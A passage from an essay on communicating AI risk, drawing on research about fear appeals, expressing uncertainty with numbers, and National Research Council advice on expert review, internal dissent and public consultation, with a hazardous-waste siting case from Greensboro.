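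Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) reached a stricter conclusion. They used only the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's sense that they could respond to it, and that measured what people actually did. In those experiments, a threat changed behaviour only if people felt able to do something about it. Both reviews can be right, since it is easier to make people say they intend to act than to make them act. Fear alone may therefore be enough to change survey answers, but it is a poor way to change behaviour.

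Most of this research is about health, where people can protect themselves by getting an injection or brushing their teeth. Some AI risks are similar. For example, a family worried about callers who imitate a relative's voice can agree on a password. Extinction is different, because nobody can protect only themselves from it, and one letter to a senator has very little effect. Readers asked to write such a letter may reasonably doubt that it will help, and the research suggests that these doubts weaken the appeal.

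A frightening message is more effective when it includes an action people can take, whether or not the danger is real. For example, a fraudster who tells a customer that their account is under attack also gives them a phone number to call. A clear instruction is therefore a sign of competent campaigning, and readers need to look separately for evidence of the danger.

### What communicators can do

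People who write about AI risk often leave out uncertainty because they fear losing the audience's trust, but this fear seems exaggerated. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, and found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal caveats reduced trust more. Writers who prefer words such as "likely" should put numbers beside them, since David Budescu and colleagues (2014) found in 24 countries that this brought readers' understanding of the IPCC's terms much closer to what the scientists intended. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest stating both sides of a probability, as Hubinger could have done, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving.

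The same guidance warns that members of a group tend to converge on one view and then become too confident in it. It recommends that each person write down an estimate before the discussion starts. An AI laboratory or a safety institute could do this and publish the spread of estimates. Outsiders would learn more from that than from a joint statement.

The National Research Council recommends that independent experts review the assessment behind a message. It also suggests showing drafts to partisans, because people with opposite values will find any slant. For example, Anthropic could send a draft warning to Emily Bender, and the AI Now Institute could send a draft about present harms to someone who works on extinction risk. These readers wouldn't need a veto, but the sender could publish the objections it rejected along with the final text.

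Organisations should also protect staff who disagree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a formal procedure for "differing professional opinions" in 1980, and the council recommends a similar one to other agencies and companies so that senior leaders hear bad news. If an AI company published a summary of such disagreements, the public would rely less on resignation posts to learn about them.

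The council also urges government officials to be very careful about trying to influence people, rather than inform them, while a controversy is unresolved and the affected groups have not had a proper hearing. Trump's posts ignored this advice, and a government campaign that told schoolchildren AI was going to kill them would ignore it too.

A company with an obvious interest can still inform people well. In the 1980s, residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, defeated one company's plan for a hazardous-waste plant after they failed to get information about it. A year and a half later, another company, ECOFLO, proposed its own plant. According to the National Research Council, ECOFLO's vice president asked the fire department, neighbours and environmentalists what worried them, answered their questions in detail and changed the plan in response. The final public hearing took 15 minutes. The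 council admits that this was an easier case than most, partly because the plant would reduce the amount of toxic waste in the area. An AI company can't consult everyone in person, but before a launch it could ask for objections, change its plan in response to the good ones, and say which objections led to changes.
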